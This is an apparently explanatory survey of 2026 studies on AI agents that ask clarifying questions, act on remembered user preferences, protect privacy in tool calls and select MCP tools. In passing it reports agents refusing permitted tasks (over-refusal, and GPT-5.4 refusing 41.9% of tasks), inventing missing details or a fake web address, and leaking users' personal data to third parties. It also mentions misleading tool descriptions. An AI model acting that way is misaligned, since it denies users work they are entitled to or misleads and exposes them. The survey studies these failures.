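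*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which questions have answers that would change the best plan. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. A simulated operator holds facts missing from the agent's records, and a conventional optimisation program calculates whether each fact changes the best plan. In one task, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, which forces a different route, while vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't affect the plan.

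Three of the four models asked questions regularly. Before submitting their first plan, they uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of them, asked 11.2 questions per task on one set of large problems but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. Over all 43 tasks, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out, though it planned well when it had every fact from the start.

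The comparison with look-alikes is somewhat harsh on the agent, because the optimisation program knows each hidden fact, while the agent has to choose its question before learning the answer. For example, Vehicle 2's new deadline turned out to be harmless, but it could have been 9:00. The operator also ignored general questions such as "any other constraints?", which many real users would answer. Still, the unusable first plans show that missing information was a serious obstacle for these models.

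### Training a model to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask, instead of having it calculate the value of each question. Three studies from 2026 did this with small models using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The studies differ mainly in what they reward.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate "clarifier" with 1.7 billion parameters. It worked alongside an agent in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. After each tool call, the clarifier read the result and decided whether to put a question to the simulated customer. Its reward was the increase in the probability it gave to the customer's true goal G*, which is L tokens long:

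reward = (1/L) × [log P(G* | conversation, question, answer) − log P(G* | conversation)]

The clarifier scored zero for asking nothing and below zero for a question that only added distracting text. During training, the simulated customer revealed details only in response to specific questions, so that the clarifier couldn't earn rewards by asking vague ones.

Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one. The trained clarifier averaged 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps overall. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.6 questions and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell.

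The average gain is only 3.7 percentage points, and that average gives 50 airline tasks as much weight as 115 shop tasks. Weighting every task equally reduces the gain to about 2.6 points. One agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in only 18% of tasks even when it had the customer's full intent from the start, so most of its failures had causes other than unclear intent. The timing is also a problem for purchases, because a question that is useful after a flight search is too late after a booking.

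Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use one reward for how to ask and another for when. Their method, CIGAsk, scores each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A frozen copy of the model calculates this, so the scoring doesn't shift as training changes the model. The second reward depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous:

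| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

They tested this on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. In a typical request, the user wants a company's operating loss carryforward but the table lists both 2018 and 2019, so the useful reply is "Which period are you asking about?" A 7-billion-parameter model trained with both rewards asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. The same base model, prompted to decide for itself whether to ask, did so on about 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones.

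Removing the second reward cut the model's questions about ambiguous requests to 17%. Removing the first reward had less effect on how often it asked but made its answers after a question less accurate. The two rewards therefore seem to teach different skills.

Asking questions on 26% of clear requests is still a high rate for an assistant. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the requests the model asked about were clear. Most requests to a real assistant may also be clear enough to act on, in which case users would notice the needless questions most.

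### Questions the user can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) add the condition that the user must be able to answer. They trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. The tasks were real software bug reports from which GPT-5 had removed information.

To decide what CLARITI should ask about, they first estimated how strongly each kind of information was associated with success on 700 such reports. Error messages and similar details of the failure came first, although the ranking was uncertain. CLARITI's reward then had four equal parts, for questions that:

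- weren't already answered in the report
- weren't generic or repetitive
- had an answer in the original, complete report
- concerned the kinds of information most associated with success

The next table shows the results on 250 reports.

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

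CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It scored 1.2 points higher, but that is a difference of three reports, too few to show that it is better. About a quarter of its questions were about the error itself, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's.

Rewarding the agent for asking questions the user could answer mattered more than any other part the researchers tested separately. Without that reward, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than when it asked no questions. A traveller can say which city they are leaving from but probably not which fare class allows a free change, so an assistant that needs the fare class should look it up.

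Even after training, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions counted as answerable. The true share may be higher, because the judge checked only the original report, and a real user might know more than they wrote down.

### Interruptions during long tasks

Each question during an hour-long task interrupts the user and may stop work until they reply, whereas in a conversation the user is already present to answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from long tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 incomplete versions. It gave five models a tool for asking a simulated user questions and measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

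On MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on real MCP servers, being able to ask questions raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. It asked at least one in 97% of its runs, although a fifth of the incomplete task versions lacked only details that agents in earlier trials had reliably worked out. It must therefore have asked needless questions in at least four fifths of the runs on those versions.

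However, asking more was sometimes better. On software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points, enough to overtake Sonnet 4.5. A developer who compared the two models only on MCP-Atlas would have concluded that GPT-5.2 asks too much.

Pu and colleagues also varied the information about the user in Sonnet 4.5's instructions, which in effect changes how burdensome a question is. The table shows the results of 300 runs with each version. Progress is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent reached.

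| Description of the user | Questions asked | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| No way to ask the user | 0 | 39.3% |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% |
| Busy but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |

The model responded sensibly to these descriptions. The first 124 questions added 16.7 points of progress, or 0.13 points each. The 80-question difference between "no description" and "waiting to answer" added 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each. A developer can therefore cut many low-value questions by describing the user's situation, but telling the model that the user is very busy also cuts some useful ones.

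### Impossible requests and approvals

Some questions become necessary only after the work has begun. In Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, agents carry out everyday tasks across nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. The benchmark has 516 tasks in which an agent must contact the user for at least one of three reasons:

- The request is underspecified, for example because the user bought two shirts and wants to return one.
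- Part of the request is impossible, because the larger size is out of stock.
- The next step needs approval, because the price has gone up.

The same decision rule applies to approval requests as to other questions, except that the assistant expects the answer to be yes. If there is a 5% chance that the user would reject a non-refundable €580 booking, asking for approval avoids an average loss of €29.

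The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks while asking all the necessary questions. It did so on 60.8% of the tasks where it needed only approval, and on 35.7% of those with two or three reasons to ask. In some approval tasks, the request includes the condition for checking with the user, so the agent didn't have to work out when to ask.

Communication with the user accounts for much of the difficulty. An agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of tasks under normal conditions and 78.1% when it had all the user's answers in advance. When the simulated user refused to reveal anything, the agent completed 12.8%.

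On failed tasks, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions. More than half of the questions they did ask were irrelevant, meaning the benchmark did not expect them, compared with 9% to 20% on successful tasks. Some agents asked a good question and received a correct answer, but then no longer followed an earlier part of the request. For example, an assistant might ask which hotel the user prefers and then book it even though it exceeds the €600 limit.

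### Do real users answer like simulated ones?

Language models played the users in all these training studies and long-task tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench. The simulated users gave more information at the start, were more cooperative, and objected less often when something went wrong, so a method that performs well with simulated users may perform differently with people.

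Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. People often wrote only that the plan was wrong. An assistant that relies on corrections may therefore need several attempts to learn what it would have learned by asking.

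But people were more helpful in some ways. Their replies contained slightly more facts on average, and the agent's first plan was unusable in 33% of sessions with people, compared with 48% with the simulated operator. After revisions, the plan was still unusable in 8% of sessions with people and 6% with the simulated operator. The participants had the hidden facts on their screens, which real users don't.

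Unhelpful replies lower the value of a question. If 43% of answers left the departure city unclear, asking about it would be worth 0.57 × €40 = €22.80, still far more than €2. At the same rate, a question worth €3 if users always answered clearly would be worth only €1.71, which is less than €2, so the assistant should no longer ask it. Developers who test with simulated users are therefore most likely to misjudge questions that are only just worth asking.

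### Uncertainty that the model doesn't notice

A larger problem is that the rule uses the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose the true chance of a wrong departure city is 20%, but the model puts it at 0.5%. It calculates an average loss of €1, less than the €2 cost of asking, and books the ticket. Because its estimate is wrong, the user actually loses €40 on average.

Chen and colleagues list guessing instead of asking among the common failures in AppWorld-UL. Some agents didn't notice that a request was incomplete or impossible, while others noticed and then invented the missing detail. Rates of asking were also low in AM-Bench, especially about missing constraints. Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical diagnoses, where mistakes are more serious.

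More reasoning effort doesn't reliably help. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's effort above the low setting, the model asked very few questions and its answers didn't consistently improve. They suggest that it used the extra effort to write a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

REVOIR partly avoids this by making the model write down several readings of the request before it acts. But if none of them includes a different departure city, the calculation gives no reason to ask about one.

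A harness can instead require confirmation based on the stakes, regardless of the model's confidence. If a mistake costs €200 and a question costs €2, asking saves money on average whenever the assistant's real error rate is above 1%, provided the user would spot the mistake. The confirmation therefore has to show the departure city, because a user who sees only "Lisbon, Thursday, €580" can't tell that the flight leaves from the wrong city.

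## How does a planner use what it knows about the user?

A planner fills gaps in a request by using remembered facts about the user to choose tools and arguments. In tests published in 2026, models were much better at finding a fact about a user than at acting on it. Agents also often passed personal information to people who didn't need it.

### One refusal, from conversation to tool call

Suppose that in May the user turned down a 06:15 flight to Madrid, explaining that new medication made early mornings difficult. The Lisbon request doesn't mention departure times, so the assistant could use this refusal to choose between a cheap early flight and a later one, but only if it gets five steps right.

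| Step | What the assistant has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Save the refusal with its date and reason | It treats the Madrid trip as a one-off and saves nothing |
| Retrieve | Find the refusal while planning the Lisbon trip | A search for "Lisbon" finds only old trips to Lisbon |
| Check | Work out whether the refusal still holds | The user finished the medication in August |
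| Infer | Decide what it means for this trip | An 08:00 flight may or may not be too early |
| Apply | Put it into a tool argument | The planner has the fact but searches without it |

If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the refusal would affect the booking only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides much the same path into profile modelling, memory, planning and action. It also separates explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which an agent infers from behaviour. The user explicitly rejected one flight, but an agent that avoids all early flights is acting on an inference.

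Later behaviour can help with the third step. Suppose the planner assigns a 50% probability to mornings still being difficult for the user, then finds that the user booked a 07:00 train in September. If someone still affected would book that train 20% of the time, and someone who had recovered would book it 80% of the time, the probability that mornings are still difficult falls to (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%.

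If the refusal does still hold, the planner could write it into the flight search:

```
{"tool": "search_flights",
 "arguments": {"to": "LIS", "date": "2026-12-10",
               "depart_after": "09:00", "arrive_before": "14:00"}}
```

Excluding early flights from the search turns a preference into a constraint. The search won't return a flight at 08:40, and if only early flights fit the €600 limit, the planner may wrongly conclude that the trip is impossible. Searching all departure times and ranking later flights higher would be safer. If the only later flight exceeds the limit, the planner can show the user both that flight and an early one within the limit, provided the choice matters enough to justify a question.

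### Storing too much

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry memories from one conversation to the next (*PersistBench*, 2026). Storing everything has drawbacks, because irrelevant text makes a model's answers worse and a fixed-size memory has to delete old entries to make room for new ones.

*Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this with PerMem-Bench, a set of invented histories for 20 users. In its basic version, a user has 54 conversations over 17 months on average. Some belong to long projects, such as planning a honeymoon, and others are one-off questions. The same subject can be a project for one user and a passing interest for another.

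The researchers tested three memory systems that each held 200 entries and deleted the oldest first when full. They then identified the one-off conversations for each system so that it could skip them. The systems then kept more of the important facts and answered more questions about them correctly. The benefit was largest when memory was small but remained with 500 entries.

Without that help, models were poor at deciding which conversations to skip. When GPT-5 mini judged each conversation on its own, it skipped 30% of the important ones. When it also kept a running outline of the user's projects, it skipped under 2% of the important conversations but stored 65% of the one-offs. The first method did worse than storing everything, and the second did only slightly better. The outline also hurt when a user's habits changed, because the model kept treating a finished project as active.

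Perfect filtering has an advantage partly because the benchmark places no facts worth remembering in one-off conversations. Real one-off conversations can contain such facts. The user might have refused the 06:15 flight when discussing a single, unimportant trip to Madrid, and an assistant that skipped that conversation would lose a fact it needs for Lisbon. Judging individual facts may therefore work better than judging whole conversations.

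### Users who have to repeat themselves

People also have preferences about how an assistant consults them, such as whether it should ask before sending a message. An assistant that remembers a user's flight preferences but forgets these will keep asking unwanted questions or acting without permission.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four simulated users modelled on television characters, with their names and workplaces changed. Each user had 14 such preferences, each with a setting for work and a setting for personal life, which were often the same. Over 99 sessions, the users never named a setting, but they reacted when the assistant got one wrong. For each user, five events each changed a setting.

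The researchers then checked whether the assistant chose the right setting in new situations. These are averages over four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Memory | Right setting | Right both at work and in personal life, where they differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search over past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
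| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Summary file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Researchers supply the setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Three of the four memory systems did no better than having no memory, and not much better than random choice, which would have scored 45.2% in the first column. The last row shows that the models nearly always chose correctly when they had the information.

Most of the failures happened at retrieval. Mem0, MemOS and the plain search look for stored text that resembles the user's latest message. In a sample of 334 cases, they gave the model a relevant preference only seven times. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. All the systems had stored the objection, but these three didn't retrieve it when the assistant was deciding whether to send another reminder.

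A planner could miss the user's refusal to take early flights in the same way, because the request "Get me to Thursday's client meeting in Lisbon" has little in common with a complaint about a morning departure to Madrid. The planner might find the complaint by searching memory again for anything about departure times just before it chooses a flight.

The summary file avoids this problem because the model reads all of it every time. It supplied a relevant preference in 60 of 111 cases. But summaries can lose the setting in which a preference applies. In a personal session, one user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and the assistant followed it at work, where the user wanted related tasks grouped. In the Lisbon example, permission to move work meetings freely could turn into permission to move a child's birthday party.

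A preference can also suit the user but not the recipient of a message. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models set preferences aside when appropriate in messages to third parties. A user who enjoys jokes in their own chats probably doesn't want one in an email asking a client to change a meeting.

A model can choose the right preference setting and still behave as usual. The models often did this with five settings, including one for short replies and one for leaving out the reasoning. Only 60% of replies for those five followed the setting well, compared with 95% for the other 25.

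### Inferring a preference and acting on it

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the later steps, from inference to tool call, in *UserToolBench*. Their benchmark, published in August, has 10 user profiles and 170 tools. They derived the profiles from real interaction records after removing identifying details.

A language model that could see the user's profile wrote a reference answer for each task, and people checked it. The models under test saw only the earlier conversations, the current request and the tool descriptions. For example, if a user asked for a hotel near an airport without giving a budget, the reference answer included the user's normal budget, and the tested model had to infer that budget from the earlier conversations.

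Each answer received two scores. Exact accuracy requires the same tools as the reference, in the same order, with the same values for the arguments that matter. Relaxed accuracy accepts any valid calls that complete the request and are consistent with whatever the history makes unambiguous. Each cell below gives exact accuracy, then relaxed accuracy.

| Model | One tool | Several tools | Missing information |
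|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 70.6% / 87.9% | 38.4% / 67.8% | 39.1% / 53.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.0% / 88.2% | 33.3% / 75.7% | 32.3% / 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.2% / 79.8% | 13.5% / 58.3% | 42.2% / 65.1% |
| Average of all nine models | 51.3% / 76.6% | 25.2% / 60.7% | 26.5% / 41.8% |

In the last column, the model had to infer the missing detail if the history contained it and ask the user if it didn't. This seems to be a separate skill, since GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the nine models in this column but the lowest exact score on tasks with several tools.

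Exact accuracy understates how many plans a user would accept, because most tasks have only one reference answer. Suppose the reference answer for the Lisbon task is to search for flights after 09:00 and then for hotels. A planner that searched for hotels first, or for flights after 08:30, could book the same 10:05 flight and the same hotel but would score zero. Plans can differ harmlessly in more ways when a task involves several tools, which may be why exact accuracy halves on those tasks while relaxed accuracy falls by only about a fifth.

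Relaxed accuracy, by contrast, can count a plan as correct when it fits the user's words but not their habits. The share of plans that users would accept therefore probably lies between the two figures.

However, many of the mismatches were serious. In a separate review of the errors, Yin and colleagues classed 29% to 66% of answers, depending on the model, as major departures from the right decision and at most 2.1% as slight ones. In one case, a user asked for details of a news article mentioned earlier and assumed the assistant could find the link. A GPT model made up a plausible web address and passed it to the tool, although it could have found the real one with its search tool.

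More user history didn't reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5.4's exact accuracy fell from 52% in the first third of a user's history to 31% in the last third, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 30% to 45%. A longer history contains more evidence about the user, but also more details irrelevant to the current request.

### Changed facts and personal limits

*P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at facts that change and requests that conflict with a user's circumstances. The researchers created 100 synthetic people from profiles that follow US census data, gave each a life story, and wrote calendar entries and messages that imply facts without stating them. For example, regular pharmacy visits might suggest an illness that no message mentions.

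The benchmark, published in October, has 4,810 cases of five types. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the five models tested, attempted every case three times. It is several releases behind the leading models of late 2026.

| Task | Lisbon example | Overall accuracy | Fully correct in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in one app | The home airport, from messages | 94.8% | 84.9% |
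| Combine messages and calendar | Who is coming to the meeting | 86.0% | 59.1% |
| Track a fact that has changed | Whether mornings are still difficult | 72.9% | 30.8% |
| Infer a broader pattern | Why the user pays more for direct flights | 74.5% | 32.4% |
| Handle a request that conflicts with a personal limit | A request for a 06:15 flight | 64.2% | 4.8% |
| All cases | | 75.5% | 34.7% |

The gap between 75.5% and 34.7% arises partly because the model got some questions right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and partly because the two columns use different standards. Overall accuracy includes partial credit, while the last column counts only answers that earned full credit every time. An answer that was half right in all three runs would add to the first figure but not the second. The model's accuracy in its worst run was 74.6%, so its average performance was stable, and many answers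 were probably incomplete every time.

The errors on changed facts fit this explanation. In 81% of them, the answer left out part of the current situation, while it gave a wrong or outdated version in only 10%. In one case, a family had planned to move to an apartment but decided to stay in their house and adapt it. The model's answer included that the move was cancelled but left out some of the reasons for staying. An assistant might similarly account for the user having finished the medication but miss that they now take a child to school on Thursdays, which still makes an early flight a bad idea.

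When a request conflicted with a personal limit, the model had to choose whether to comply, warn, ask, suggest an alternative or refuse. The most common error, at 38% of failures, was misjudging the limit. For example, if a user with diabetes asks for chocolate, an assistant that doesn't connect the request with the illness will order it.

Another 14% of failures were over-refusals, in which the model recognised a reason for caution and then blocked something the user could reasonably choose. For example, an assistant might refuse to book any early flight because of a remark the user made in May. A warning would take the remark into account and still let the user change their mind. Unsafe actions made up 9% of failures, so a developer who trained the model only to be more cautious could easily increase over-refusals, which were already more common.

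All the messages and calendar entries were in the model's context, and adding more irrelevant ones made no significant difference to accuracy, so finding the evidence was not the main difficulty. Together with the results on consultation preferences, this suggests that better retrieval is necessary but won't be enough, because models also fail to use facts already in their context.

### Each tool call can disclose something

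A planner often has to send a fact about the user to someone else in order to use it. An airline receives the passenger's name, a hotel learns when a guest will arrive, and a colleague reads why a meeting has to move. A user who sees only the final reply may never know what information the tool calls contained.

An assistant's permissions normally control which tools it may call, not what information it may include in those calls. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a postal address is appropriate in a delivery request but not in a request for product support. The assistant may need access to the address during both tasks, but having access doesn't determine where it may send the address.

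Contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, offers a way to decide. It treats privacy as a matter of whether information flows in a way that suits its setting, rather than whether it stays secret. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of a flow, all of which have to fit the norms of the setting. Here they are for the user's medication:

| Feature | In May | In December |
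|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant | The client |
| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Terms of sharing | To avoid unsuitable flights | None, since the client needs only an arrival time |

Only the first flow is appropriate, though both carry the same fact. A simple list of secrets couldn't distinguish them, because it would either keep the medication from the assistant or let the assistant tell anyone about it.

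Under the related principle of data minimisation, an assistant should use or send only what the task requires. In testing, this principle and contextual integrity can give different results. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), AgentDAM, a 2025 test of web agents, counts any use of the sensitive data in its prompts as a leak, whoever receives it. But under contextual integrity, giving a passport number to an airline that needs it is not a leak.

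Both principles constrain the arguments and order of a planner's tool calls. The assistant can compare fares at five airlines without giving a name, then identify the passenger only to the one it books with. To respect the user's refusal of early flights, it can send "depart_after" without giving the reason. It can also request every flight and discard the early ones itself, so that the airline doesn't learn of the preference, but then it has a longer list to read.

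### How often agents share too much

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague an update, in which nobody tried to trick the agent. The agent could see the user's calendar, messages, to-do list and other apps, which held some items it had to share and others it had to leave out.

Twelve agents leaked something in more than half of the tasks, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Agents that were better at the task did not reliably leak less. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything necessary in 96.6% of tasks and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything necessary in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of tasks, partly because it refused 41.9% of them. It leaked in 32.4% of the tasks it attempted (18.8 ÷ (100 − 41.9)).

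These rates don't show how often agents leak in normal use, because the researchers searched for tasks that had made other agents leak. Some of the judgements are also debatable. In one task, the user asked the agent to check their to-do list and send Nora the remaining items. Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12, and the benchmark counted four as leaks, including ones about a vet and a plumber. Many people would say the agent did what the user asked.

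*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from October that covers newer models, ran 12 combinations of model and harness on 936 tasks across 11 apps. The share of tasks in which a combination leaked information ranged from 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. All 12 combinations completed more than 93% of the tasks. The harness also affected how often a model leaked information, since Claude Opus 5 did so in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw.

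These rates are also high by design, because the researchers kept only tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. The differences between kinds of information are more useful:

| Information | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| US social security numbers | 29.4% |
| Credit card details | 17.1% |

Agents seem to recognise data that looks sensitive but miss data whose sensitivity depends on who receives it, such as the preferences and booking details an assistant handles on the Lisbon trip. Agents leaked most from the calendar, which the planner has to read first.

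### Sharing less without doing less

In Goel and Gurevych's test, agents did better when instructed to name the recipient and list what would be appropriate for that person before writing anything. Across three models, leakage in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages containing everything necessary rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Using a separate model to remove sensitive items from finished messages also cut leaks, but it reduced the share of complete messages to 22.5% because that model lacked information about what the task required.

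Instructions don't always work so well. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave models synthetic profiles with more than 100 facts per user and found that prompts about privacy led them to share everything or nothing. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *CI-Work* that larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem in office tasks either.

Developers can instead build the limits into the software around the model. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that a memory should record the context in which the user supplied each fact, and that the system should check whether a new use fits that context. It links this to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires systems to be designed with safeguards. Dong and colleagues built a monitor that checks the purpose and destination of each value before a tool call runs, mainly to defend against hostile text in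 outside data.

For the refusal of early flights, the memory could store the time and the reason as separate fields:

```
{"prefers": "no departures before 09:00",
 "reason": "medication",
 "learned": "2026-05-12, Madrid trip",
 "may_share": {"airlines": ["prefers"], "client": []}}
```

The harness could then pass the time to a flight search and withhold the reason, even if the planner had included both in the call. The date would also give the planner a reason to check whether the preference still holds. But someone has to write the sharing rules, and a language model that wrote them from a passing remark in May could misjudge the context, just as it does when it writes an email.

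## How does a planner find the right tools?

A planner chooses tools by reading short descriptions of them. When there are too many descriptions to read, the planner depends on a search to find the relevant tools. In tests published in 2026, models were good at choosing from a short list that contained the right tools, but searches often left at least one necessary tool off the list.

### What a planner knows about a tool

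A service that offers a tool through MCP supplies a name, a description in prose, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. Some developers also add example calls. An airline's booking tool might look like this:

```
{"name": "book_flight",
 "description": "Books a flight for a passenger.",
 "inputSchema": {
   "properties": {"flight_id": {"type": "string"},
                  "passenger": {"type": "string"}},
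   "required": ["flight_id", "passenger"]}}
```

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the planner sees only this text, not the program behind it. The text often omits facts that matter to a plan.

| Missing fact | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The tool charges the card at once | The planner books before it has checked the total |
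| Preconditions | A flight ID expires 15 minutes after the search | The planner waits for the user's approval, and the booking fails |
| Return value | The tool returns a reservation, not a ticket | The planner reports the trip as booked |
| Reliability | One call in ten times out | The planner has no alternative ready |
| Price | The service adds a €15 fee | A €590 trip costs €605 |

Wang and colleagues checked 10,831 MCP servers for 18 kinds of fault in their descriptions. They found 3,449 cases where the description misstated a parameter's meaning and 3,093 where it omitted what the tool returns. The most common fault, with 7,894 cases, was a generic name such as "read_file" that other tools also used. A planner connected to several services can't tell such tools apart by name. Anthropic advises developers to namespace their tools, for example by starting every calendar tool's name with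 "calendar_".

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers. It found at least one fault in 97.1% of them, and 56% didn't state the tool's purpose clearly. Fuller descriptions raised agents' task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points, so most of these faults probably don't make a tool unusable.

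Well-known companies' servers have the same problem. In *I lint-scanned 36 popular MCP servers*, Li (2026) gave low grades to 11 of them, including the official MongoDB and Notion servers. Most of the errors were parameters with no description. Li traces this to software that generates schemas from program code. Such software records that an argument called "url" is text, but not which address it should contain.

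### How descriptions change the choice

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a better description makes a model more likely to choose a tool. They took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, such as managing calendars, and rewrote the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, then chose a server for 100 requests per group. It picked the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

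That 20% is a theoretical baseline, not a measure of how often the model chose those servers before the rewrite, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The experiment also measured only which of the five servers the model chose, and all five could do the job. An airline might therefore win bookings from AI assistants by describing its tool well, without offering better fares. Someone could also write a description to mislead the planner.

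In a second experiment, the researchers varied one quality of the description at a time. A clear statement of what the tool does and when to use it had the largest effect, raising the selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy added 8.8 percentage points, completeness 5.9, and brevity only 1.5. Completeness mattered more when the request was detailed, probably because the model then had more details to match.

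### Four ways to handle a large catalogue

An assistant with a calendar, email and a few travel services might have several dozen tools. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform with about 8,200 tools, whose definitions together exceed the context window of every model tested.

The simplest approach is to show the planner every tool. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical tool schema at 200 to 800 tokens, so 100 tools would take 20,000 to 80,000 tokens at every step. A longer list can also make the choice harder. In *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026), three small, older models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each chose the right tool about 98% of the time from a list of ten and about 88% from a list of 100. Current models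 may handle long lists better, although irrelevant tools also made GPT-5's plans worse in the Agent Planning Benchmark.

A developer can instead have a program retrieve the tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request. When Laddha and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash all 2,000 tools in a larger catalogue, the model chose correctly 65% of the time. Cutting the list to ten with this kind of search raised accuracy to 76%. But a keyword search lowered accuracy to 59%, because 39% of the lists it produced were missing the right tool.

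The planner can also search for tools itself. The instructions for *ParaAgent* (2026) give the model three options at each turn: search for tools by describing the capabilities it lacks, call tools it has already found, or answer the user. For the Lisbon trip, it could search for a calendar tool first, then for flight tools once it knows when the meeting is. It can search again if a later step needs something unexpected, but each search takes time and tokens.

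Finally, a search can follow known dependencies between tools. For example, "book_flight" needs a flight ID, which "search_flights" produces, so a program can be set to add "search_flights" whenever it selects "book_flight". *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) gives the model a similar rule. If none of its current tools can advance the task, the model must name a kind of information it already has and the kind it needs next, then search for one tool that takes the former as input and returns the latter.

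### Vector retrieval, step by step

Searching by meaning relies on an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers. It gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The system that Mudunuri and colleagues built works as follows:

1. It asks each connected MCP server for its tools.
2. For each tool, it writes a short text containing the name, purpose and parameters.
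3. The embedding model converts each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, which a database stores.
4. When a request arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector.
5. The database compares the request's vector with those of the tools.
6. The K most similar tools go to the planner, with their full schemas.

The comparison uses the dot product. For a request q and a tool t,

similarity(q, t) = Σ qᵢ × tᵢ

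If every vector has length 1, the result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose vectors had only three numbers and the Lisbon request became (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Tool | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| search_flights | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 |
| find_events | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.80 |
| book_flight | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.77 |
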